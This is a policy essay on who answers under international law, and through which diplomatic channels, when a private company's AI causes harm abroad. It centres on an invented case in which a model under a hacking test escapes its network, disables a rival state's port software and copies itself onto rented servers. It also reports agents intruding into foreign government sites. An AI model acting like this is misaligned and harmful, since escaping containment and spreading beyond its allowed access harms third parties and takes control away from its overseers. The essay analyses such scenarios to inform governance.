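Space law treats private companies differently. In negotiations in the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to allow companies. Their compromise became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whoever carries them out, and requires a state's "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities. A victim of damage caused by a private satellite therefore does not have to prove that a government controlled the satellite's operator.

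China invoked this rule in December 2021, when it complained to the United Nations that SpaceX's Starlink satellites had twice come so close to its space station that the station had to move, and reminded other states that they are responsible for their private operators. The United States replied that neither approach had been close enough to require an emergency warning. Because the rule covers private operators, neither government had to argue about whether SpaceX was part of the American state.

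An AI treaty on this model would make each government license its frontier developers, supervise them after release and answer for them abroad. A rival would always know which government to hold responsible, and a home government could not gain by ignoring what its developers do. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, which would achieve part of the same result. It accepts that human rights law does not require companies themselves to take precautions against AI as an existential threat, so a foreign government could hold only the state to such a duty.

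A rule for AI copied from Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would face serious objections. A rocket launch happens in one place and anyone with radar can see it, whereas a company based in California might train a model in the Gulf with engineers in London. It is not obvious which state's "national activity" that would be. Lawyers already dispute whether developing AI software for use in space makes the developer's home state responsible under the treaty. Article VI also requires continuing supervision, which would be impossible for an open-weight model because even the developer cannot supervise the copies.

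The rule would also be politically hard to adopt. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) finds that states broadly agree on what many norms for space should be, but currently have no workable way to turn even those into binding law. Governments agree on much less about AI. The rule would also have a drawback in a crisis, because it would make every company's accident a matter for its government from the first hour. China's complaint about Starlink was manageable partly because nobody had been hurt.

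### An invented case: the port

Suppose a company in state A tests a model's hacking ability on a simulated port. Someone has configured the network wrongly, so the model reaches the internet and enters the computers of a real port in state B, A's rival. It disables the software that directs the cranes, and trade through the port stops, though nobody is hurt. The model also starts copies of itself on rented servers in A before the company notices.

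Similar incidents have happened on a smaller scale. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk! by the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, mentions that OpenAI's agents took over a German website and that one of them hacked an Australian government site.

#### Attribution

On these facts the company's act is not A's. The table shows how the answer could change with one additional fact.

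| Additional fact | Is the intrusion attributable to A? |
|---|---|
| A's regulators approved the test in advance | No, though they may have been careless |
| A's armed forces paid for the test and left the company to run it | Probably not |
| A's officials chose the simulated targets and supervised the test | Arguable |
| A's own cyber agency ran the model | Yes, even if the model exceeded its orders |
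| A's leaders decided to leave the copies running to put pressure on B | Yes, at least from then on |

The third case is the hardest. Under the Commission's commentary, a state remains responsible for people under its effective control even if they ignore particular instructions, but not for conduct that was only incidental to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". An AI model that leaves its test environment fits the second description almost literally. B would answer that a government that supervises a hacking test must accept the risk of an escape.

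The fourth case is simpler. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that if a state organ fields a system, the conduct is the state's, whether a person or the system carried out the individual action. Autonomy makes it harder to say which person is to blame, but that is a separate question from whether the state is responsible.

B would also have to identify an obligation that the intrusion broke. Van Benthem explains that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with inherently governmental functions. Stopping a customs office might count as such interference, but stopping a commercial crane probably would not. It is unsettled whether the violation has to be intentional, and Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate binding rule for cyber operations. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki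 (2026) attributes such disagreements to a trade-off in which a strict rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own operations abroad.

#### Due diligence

B's stronger claim is that A failed to prevent or stop the harm. Much depends on what A knew and when. A probably did enough if it learned of the test only when the cranes stopped and had the servers shut down that afternoon. It probably did not if B sent it the addresses of the servers and it took two days to contact the firm that rented them out. This assumes that A's duty to prevent or stop such harm is binding. If the duty is only a voluntary norm, B can complain that A behaved irresponsibly, but not that A broke the law.

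A might also be at fault for what it did before the test. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, which means the harm would not have occurred without the conduct, from legal causation, which also depends on how direct and foreseeable the harm was. In early 2026 a government might have said that nobody could have foreseen a model leaving its test and attacking a third party. That excuse is much weaker after that summer's intrusions, at least for a government that lets its frontier AI companies run such tests without any safety rules.

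#### What the victim may do

B can always respond with acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as banning the company's products or expelling diplomats. If A has broken international law, B can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise breach B's obligations to A. For example, B could suspend a shipping agreement with A. Countermeasures must be proportionate, may not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible. Their purpose is to make A stop and repair the damage, so they must end once it has.

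However badly the company behaved, B may take countermeasures against A only if A itself committed a wrongful act, either because it is responsible for the intrusion or because it neglected a binding duty. A state that misjudges this may itself break international law. In the first days of a crisis, B would have the port's records but very little of the evidence inside A, and *Corfu Channel* suggests it could not lawfully break into the company's computers to get more.

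A plea of necessity does not depend on A's guilt. Under Article 25, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. It may not use the plea if it contributed to the situation. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, spilling oil. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

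B might have a good case for disabling the rented servers remotely if the copies were still attacking the port and A did not answer. The case would fail if a telephone call to A would have been enough, even if calling was slower or less convenient. It would also fail once the attack was over. Necessity offers even less support for preventive action against a company that is only building a dangerous model. A future peril can count, but the evidence has to establish it, and apprehension alone is not enough. A leader who thinks there is a 70% chance of a ruinous shift in power may see a strategic reason to act but would have trouble justifying it in law.

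To use force, B would have to claim self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments say that a state may use force against a private group abroad if the group has carried out an armed attack and its host state is unwilling or unable to deal with it. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, calls this reading of the law controversial. Idle cranes would probably not count as an armed attack anyway. Deaths from a collision or an explosion would give B a much stronger case for self-defence and make a crisis far more likely.

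B probably could not get a quick ruling on any of this. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the *Nicaragua* case, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Even in the *Alabama* claims, which both sides agreed to arbitrate, the decision came ten years after the ship sailed.

### The price of control

These rules give governments a reason not to supervise their AI companies too closely. A government that places officials inside a company and approves its tests will probably prevent some intrusions. But it will also know more when one happens, and its rivals will find it easier to show that it could have acted.

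Suppose a government leaves its AI companies alone, they cause ten serious intrusions abroad in a decade, and the government is legally responsible for 5% of them. Close supervision cuts the number of intrusions to two but makes the government responsible for 40% of them. The government is then responsible for an expected 0.8 intrusions instead of 0.5, even though foreign victims suffer only a fifth as many. These figures are invented, but they show how a policy that makes everyone safer could increase a government's legal risk.

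Ignorance protects a state less than this suggests. The *Alabama* arbitrators refused to accept weak domestic laws as an excuse, and the judges in *Corfu Channel* were willing to infer what Albania must have known. A company's acts might count as the state's if the state chooses the targets and runs the operations, but not if it only licenses the company, inspects it or orders it to stop, because a regulator does not direct the operations it regulates. A government can therefore take on considerable power to prevent accidents without becoming legally responsible for them, provided it uses that power when something goes wrong. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could have a model switched off within hours, so it would struggle to convince a foreign victim that it had no means of stopping one.

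## Can channels between governments handle a crisis that a company started?

A company's home government that has switched off a dangerous model still has to explain to its rival what happened, and the rival has to respond. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for messages about AI incidents. As of early December, neither government was known to have announced that the channel was in use.

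### What the two governments have agreed

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and lasted one day. Presidents Biden and Xi had arranged them six months earlier at a summit where, as Ruhl recalls, Biden stressed the need to avoid miscommunication. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation, later joined Anthropic and represented it before the Senate in December 2025. A Chinese official might remember that when judging how independent the company is of the US government.

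The next agreement came at the Beijing summit of May 2026, when China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, add that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The first session seems to have come about four months after the summit. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

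Each side had reasons to distrust the other's motives. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued the talks as a way to learn about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

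Trump and Xi went further at their Washington summit in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Each provides for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026".

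The White House text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had accepted the term, but that the Chinese text kept "AI". This difference is probably harmless, and it matters less than the lack of a definition of an incident in either text.

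ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the same summit produced a plan for the two governments to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The governments could end up using either the AI safety channel or the military one to discuss a company's accident, depending on which computers it hit.

Details were slow to follow. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue's first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻.

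Bessent described the plans most fully in a speech in New York on 10 November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

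Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no public report that the dialogue itself met separately that month. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for better coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention the channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese account. The dialogue may have met quietly, or officials may have counted the leaders' own conversation as a session.

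The one concrete result Bessent described afterwards concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises cover what governments do with their own forces, so neither would apply if a company's model escaped from a test.

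The channel's working rules also remain unknown. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 17 November 2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents would require a message, or what either side should do after receiving one. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

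### Do the talks cover companies?

The protocol Bessent proposed in May was about "non-state actors", a phrase with no public official definition. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, the Brookings fellow Chan uses it for individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and other malicious groups. The essay grew out of an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and security. Bessent's wording suggests the same meaning, since nobody would try to keep a powerful model away from the company that built it. Such a protocol would treat companies as places from which criminals and terrorists might obtain a model.

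Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the same collection, is less comfortable with the division. He places private companies where state regulation and non-state use meet, and doubts that commitments between governments are enough without industry.

The September texts do not use the phrase, and they refer to incidents without naming who might cause them. According to EconoTimes, Bessent later described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. Private companies build America's leading models, so the description makes sense only if it includes theirs. The talks therefore seem to have first focused on criminals and terrorists and then widened to include companies' accidents, although no official is known to have described them that way.

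### How the older lines performed

Washington and Beijing have had a hotline since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Neither has been reliable. Karson and Koh report that calls on the hotline went unanswered after two incidents. In May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan.

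The defence line went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China cancelled several related military dialogues in protest, but did not formally suspend the line. It went unused again in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Chinese defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart that day, and his ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

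The equipment worked on these occasions. Chinese officials may have stayed silent because the leadership had not settled its position, or because they wanted to show anger by refusing a call. Either could happen again after an AI incident.

Another drawback of the defence line is that each side needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That might be acceptable for discussing next month's exercises, but it is too slow for a cyberattack in progress.

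In one encouraging case, in October 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming, reportedly over the defence line, according to Ruhl. Milley could speak with authority about American military plans, but an official calling about a company's model would have to rely on what the company had said.

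The crises of 1999 and 2001 also ended peacefully despite the unanswered calls. China's president, Jiang Zemin, spoke to President Clinton a week after the bombing, and China released the crew of the surveillance plane after eleven days. The governments could wait to talk because the bombing and the collision were already over, but a model still running inside foreign computers may do more damage every hour.

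The new AI channel could suffer from the same political interruptions. Its first session was part of the trade talks, and Bessent, who leads those talks for the United States, also speaks for the channel. If the trade truce collapsed, the officials in charge of the AI talks would also be handling the trade dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the improved relationship.

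### A design for incident messages

After the Beijing summit, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed a channel for civilian agencies to share technical facts. Participation would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. Officials would exchange routine messages in quiet periods so that the line would be familiar when they needed it.

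Karson and Koh suggest the State Department for the American side, since it already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with support from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration. CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration would supply people who understand the messages. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political disputes. But foreign ministries also take orders from political leaders, so using civilian agencies reduces that risk without removing it.

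They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. An escaped model attacking a power grid would qualify. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos would not, because nothing had gone wrong, and neither would DeepSeek's release of R1. The weaknesses in encryption probably wouldn't qualify either. A channel designed around this definition would not help in several of the episodes that have alarmed governments so far.

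#### Leaving out attribution

Karson and Koh's channel would deal with risks that both governments share, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties, loss of control and unintended effects across borders. It would exclude disputes about who was responsible, and governments would handle clearly hostile acts by states through other channels. An engineer could then report that a model has escaped without having to defend American policy, and the governments would be less likely to use the channel to trade accusations.

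A government has to decide which kind of event it faces before it can choose the channel. If a Chinese port stopped working, officials in Beijing would not know whether the cause was an American company's accident or an American attack, and they would want to ask that first. Chan hopes for more from a dedicated line. In one of his examples, criminals disguise an attack to look as if it came from another country, and officials use the line to work out where it began.

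The two positions are closer than they appear. Washington could use the IAPS channel to report that a company's model had escaped, list the addresses of the servers it was using, and explain how to block it. If Beijing believed the message, that would settle where the attack came from without starting an argument over blame. If the attacks then stopped when Washington said they would, Beijing would have confirmation that the right servers were off, but not proof that the escape had been an accident. To discuss that question, leaders would need a political line open at the same time.

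### From the company to the rival

A warning about a company's model has to pass through three organisations. The company must notice the incident and decide to report it. The home government must check the report, work out which agency is in charge and agree on what it can reveal. The rival government must then get the message to someone with authority before that person acts on a different explanation.

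American law does little to speed up the first step, the company's report to government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from January 2027. Under both laws, developers report to a state agency, which has no duty to notify the Chinese government.

Many dangerous incidents might not have to be reported to the state. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Damage to property alone generally counts only if it exceeds $1 billion. A developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A model that shut down a foreign port without hurting anyone might meet none of these conditions. Karson and Koh call both countries' incident reporting underdeveloped,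 but they think the governments should build the channel anyway because waiting for better domestic systems would take too long.

China sets shorter deadlines for victims of cyberattacks to report them. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. If an American model attacked a Chinese port, the Chinese government would therefore probably learn of the attack well before the US government.

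Companies sometimes report incidents much faster than the law requires, but they also sometimes find out late. EconoTimes reported in November that one of OpenAI's models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June, during an internal exercise. Australian officials may have heard about it before the public did, but five months is a long time for outsiders not to know that a foreign company's model had been inside a government system.

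#### Twelve hours at a port

Suppose the port in the earlier legal example is Chinese and the company is Californian. The model escapes at 2 a.m. on a summer Saturday in California, which is 5 a.m. in Washington and 5 p.m. in China. The events and times below are invented, though the one-hour report follows the Chinese rule.

| Hours after the cranes stop | What happens | Who knows the cause |
|---|---|---|
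| 0 | The model leaves its test network and disables the port's software | Nobody |
| 1 | The port's operator reports an attack to the Chinese authorities | Nobody |
| 3 | Investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States, and a naval base that shares the harbour goes on alert | Nobody, though Beijing suspects Washington |
| 4 | Beijing asks for an explanation, and the American duty officer has none | Nobody |
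| 6 | An engineer starts work and stops the test, but copies of the model keep running elsewhere | A few employees |
| 9 | After consulting lawyers, the company calls its contacts in government | The company and a few officials |
| 12 | The server firm shuts down the copies, and Washington explains the accident to Beijing | Both governments, if Beijing believes the explanation |

Formal procedures would be far too slow here. If either defence ministry asked for a call at hour 3, the 48-hour rule would delay it until hour 51. The New York and California reporting deadlines start running when the company discovers the incident, at hour 6. If the incident qualified, the company would have until hour 78 to report to New York and until hour 366 to report to California, more than two weeks after the cranes stopped.

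The most dangerous period is between hours 4 and 9. The American duty officer truthfully says that Washington knows nothing, but an official hiding an attack would say the same. Chinese leaders might use those hours to prepare a counterattack, and the naval alert could alarm American forces, which would not know why it had begun.

In this example, the company could save much more time by monitoring its own tests than by reporting sooner under a stricter rule. If it had called the government one hour after discovering the escape instead of three, Washington's explanation would have reached Beijing at hour 10. If someone had been watching the test overnight and had noticed the escape within half an hour, the explanation would have arrived at hour 6.5, even with the same delay for lawyers.

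Beijing could also use the channel to give Washington information about the attack. Bessent described each government warning the other about its own models, but Washington has nothing to warn about before hour 9. At hour 4, Beijing could send the addresses of the attacking servers along with its question. American officials could then ask the server firm who had rented them, wake the AI company's executives and have the copies shut down, perhaps by hour 7.

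That would require Chinese officials to hand over technical evidence to the government they suspected of attacking them. An intelligence service would be reluctant, because the evidence could show an attacker what the defenders had seen. Regular practice might make officials more willing to share a few server addresses, which reveal little. This is perhaps the strongest argument for the routine exchanges that Karson and Koh recommend.

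### George's requirements without a chain of command

George based his requirements on confrontations in which governments commanded the forces that alarmed the other side. Some of those requirements would still work on the day of the port accident.

Keeping aims limited would, if anything, be easier. Washington wanted nothing from the attack, so it would have no demands to moderate. Beijing could ask for a shutdown of the copies, an account of what happened and payment for the damage. It might also be tempted to demand a halt to American frontier AI development, but Washington would refuse and start to doubt that the port was Beijing's real concern.

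Both governments could also still limit how they respond. Beijing could disconnect the port from the internet, which would threaten nobody, before considering an attack on servers in the United States. Washington could keep its own forces away from the area.

Political control fails at first in this example. Unlike Kennedy with his blockade, the president learns of the act nine hours late and can stop it only through the company and the firm that rents out the servers. The president regains control once those firms have switched the model off, but might never regain it if the model is open-weight.

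Pauses do more harm in such a crisis, because an escaped model can keep spreading while Beijing considers its answer. This applies only while an attack continues. After the announcement of Mythos, both governments were able to take months and did so.

A crisis that a company started would do the most harm to clear signaling. Chinese leaders would look for a message in the accident, even though no one meant it as a signal. Other people would then add their own messages, as the head of Cloudflare did during the alarm over encryption. Executives, employees and competitors could offer explanations of a port attack before officials had one, and the US government has little legal power to stop them. Beijing would have to decide which of these people, if any, spoke for the United States.

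Governments can use diplomacy at every step, as long as someone answers the call. The rule against blows that force the other side to retaliate immediately is weaker here, because nobody chose how hard the first blow would be. The model happened to stop cranes, but with a different misconfiguration it could have disabled a hospital or the naval base next door. Both leaders could still follow the rule in their later moves.

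A face-saving way out would probably be easier to find than in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Beijing could accept a company's apology and compensation without appearing to give way to the US government, and Washington could punish the company without admitting to aggression.

### The optimists' reply

An optimist could argue that this comparison sets too high a standard for governments. Kennedy did not control the Soviet missiles in Cuba either, or the submarine officers who nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. Crisis management has always meant controlling one's own response to events that somebody else started. On this view, a company cannot start a war as long as the two leaders can hold back their armed forces.

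The optimist could add that a company's act is easier to disown than a military one. In 1999 Washington said that an American bomber had destroyed the Chinese embassy by mistake because the CIA had chosen the target using outdated maps, and many Chinese people did not believe it. After the port accident, Beijing would only have to believe that a technology company had been careless with a test. Several companies were similarly careless in the summer of 2026, so the explanation would be familiar and plausible.

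Both arguments have some force, and they fit what has happened so far. No government treated the known intrusions as attacks by the United States, even without a working channel. But the first argument is weaker for the victim. The home government can easily restrain its forces because nobody has attacked it, while the victim has to restrain itself when its systems are failing and it knows least about the cause. In the timeline, Chinese leaders have to hold back for twelve hours. They probably would for a commercial port, but might not if the model had entered an air defence network during a confrontation over Taiwan.

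The second argument is also limited, because if governments routinely excuse intrusions as companies' accidents, a state that wants to attack a rival will have a reason to disguise its operation as one. The rival's intelligence service will know this. Each explanation that proves true makes the next more believable, but a single false one would cast doubt on all of them, and a channel limited to technical facts could not restore trust.

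## Would state control or company participation make such crises easier to manage?

In the imagined port accident, the US government learned of the escaped model nine hours late and could stop it only through private firms. The government could try to avoid this by taking control of the most capable models, developing them jointly with its allies, or leaving them with the companies and giving those companies a role in managing crises.

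### State control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes state control as a continuum, with formal seizure at the far end. Short of that, a government can demand information, take custody of model weights, approve releases or decide who gets access.

The essay predicts that the US government will move in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then permission for some releases, then classified development and priority claims on hardware. It expects seizure to become a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis occurs. *Soft Nationalization* similarly predicts that the government will try one policy after another and nationalise only as a last resort. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government purchases among the usual first steps.

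The best argument for state control is that someone would clearly be in charge in a crisis. The Cairo Review says cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has institutions with both the skill to test models and authority over national security and diplomacy.

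A government official who held a model's weights and approved its releases could tell Beijing what the model does, postpone a launch during a confrontation over Taiwan, and order a shutdown without waiting for a company's lawyers. Government employees would also be easier to keep quiet than a chief executive, so Beijing would hear fewer conflicting messages.

Ownership would help less with an accident. In the port timeline, it would save the three hours that the company spent consulting lawyers, so Washington's explanation would reach Beijing at hour 9 instead of hour 12. The staff would still discover the escape at hour 6, because state ownership would not ensure that someone was watching the monitors on a Saturday night. Beijing would also find the explanation harder to accept, since Washington would have to say that its own project had attacked a Chinese port by mistake. Legally, the intrusion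 would also be an act of the United States.

#### A bid for power

Critics fear that a rival state would see a national AI project as an attempt to dominate it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy. If Washington adopted the commission's plan, the Chinese government would have reason to consider a ruinous shift in power more likely and preventive action more appealing.

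Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, considers how China might respond to a single project. China might centralise and speed up its own programme, try harder to steal the American model weights, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be harder to steal from than several companies, but its weights would also be worth more to a thief. Attacks might also come earlier, before the project's defences were ready.

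Forethought also acknowledges that pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States more room to slow down when the technology becomes most dangerous. But leaders who had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but the group warns against confidence in either direction.

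The critics' argument is weaker if Beijing already regards American AI companies as part of the state. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts cite Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon and the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA as evidence that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often make a similar assumption about China, treating its AI companies as effectively nationalised. If so, a formal takeover would do little to change what either side believes.

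Even so, the critics are probably right, because nationalisation would change what a rival can see as well as what it believes. Rivals can learn about companies' work because companies sell their models to the public, examine one another's products and employ people who sometimes resign in protest. A state programme could end most of this openness. The Manhattan Project hid its budget from Congress and even the vice president. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments may need early agreements against secret AI projects, because otherwise no country could trust that its rivals had none.

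One government's takeover could also prompt another's. A Cairo Review essay argues that China has little need to seize its AI companies, because it can steer them through licensing, procurement and access to computing power. A seizure might also drive away the best researchers. But the essay says Beijing could change its mind, perhaps above all if there were evidence that American or allied laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms whose incentives did not match the state's.

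State control would also have drawbacks at home. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that it would slow innovation and increase cronyism. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless or insecure central project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

Much of the effect of nationalisation would depend on why the government took over. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes nationalising the companies only if they fail financially, and turning them into national laboratories under democratic control. Beijing might find the rescue of two failing companies less alarming than a new Manhattan Project, provided it believed the laboratories would stay civilian.

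The most useful parts of state control for managing a crisis are the powers to delay a release and to shut a model down. A government can have both without owning a company, and the US government already has much of both in practice. Giving these powers a clear legal basis and naming the official who uses them would provide most of the benefits of ownership, with less risk of appearing to seek dominance. However, a rival state would hold the government responsible for every release it approved.

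### A project shared with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. The partners would pool money, chips, energy and researchers, and carry out the largest training runs at shared sites in the United States. The partnership would exclude China because Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high. The closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and several allies help pay for.

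Belfield ranks this allied project against private and national ones. In the table, 1 is the best.

| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to fuel a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are the judgement of one scholar, Belfield, who presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. They suggest that someone can support government involvement and still think a purely national project is more likely than private companies to start a conflict.

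The allied project's main advantage in a crisis is that it would be hard to use for a surprise attack. A rival may fear that one national leader will secretly decide to strike first with advanced AI, but it has less to fear if that leader would first have to persuade several allied governments and companies without a leak. The partners would also have to tell one another when a large training run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. Belfield suggests giving rivals redacted versions of the risk assessments and test results.

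How much this reassures a rival depends on what the allies can block. Belfield expects that, to avoid gridlock, Washington would make the decisions, while its allies would receive notice, give advice and keep the right to leave. The allies could then expose a planned attack but not veto it. Giving them vetoes would reassure the rival more but make the project much slower.

Suppose each of six allies is 80% likely to go along quietly with a secret attack. If they decide independently, there is only a 26% chance that all six will do so. Now suppose a model has escaped, all six allies must approve the shutdown, and each is 90% likely to answer the phone within an hour. The chance of reaching them all in that hour is only 53%.

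Separate rules for starting and stopping would avoid most of this problem. Every partner would have to approve a training run or a military use, but any one of them could order an immediate shutdown. Belfield describes a way to enforce the first rule with chips that will not begin a training run until all parties have approved it cryptographically. A partner might abuse the second rule to gain leverage in another dispute, but a needless pause would usually do less harm than an escaped model that nobody had the authority to stop.

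The proposal does less to ease a rival's fear of falling behind. Belfield sees a clear lead over China as an advantage, since partners who are well ahead don't need to compromise on safety. China would see the same lead as a larger shift in power to come, backed by a coalition that also controls the supply of advanced chips. A redacted safety test could show that no attack was under way, but it could not guarantee how the coalition would act after it had won.

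A partnership also could not be set up soon. Belfield ranks it last for feasibility, acknowledges that such institutions could take years or decades to build, and notes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

### Giving companies a role

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, point out that private companies hold most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it fails. They want AI developers to expand trusted ways of sharing that information with governments, and to build crisis coordination into existing industry bodies. The companies would keep their models, but officials would already have some information when a rival state asks what has happened.

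Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that includes companies. Their think tank, IAPS, also produced the design for an incident channel, and the forum would add regular meetings to such a channel. Participants would agree on definitions of risks and incidents, exchange routine information, set procedures for notifying the other side, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives.

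The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such mechanisms that talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But the maritime talks were among the dialogues that China cancelled over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

Companies could contribute most to the definitions and the reviews, because their engineers know what an escape looks like in the records and which facts matter in the first hour. Companies could also make a later explanation more believable. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, argue that if a developer disclosed a weakness in a model before an incident involving that weakness, a rival has more reason to believe the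 incident was a malfunction.

One objection to company participation is that companies have commercial motives and no mandate to speak for a state. A company might play down its own mistake to protect its share price, or use a meeting on accidents to lobby about chip exports. MacCarthy and Schonander want governments' own technical experts to hold the official talks. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, takes a middle position in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, in which governments draw on companies' expertise but make the decisions themselves.

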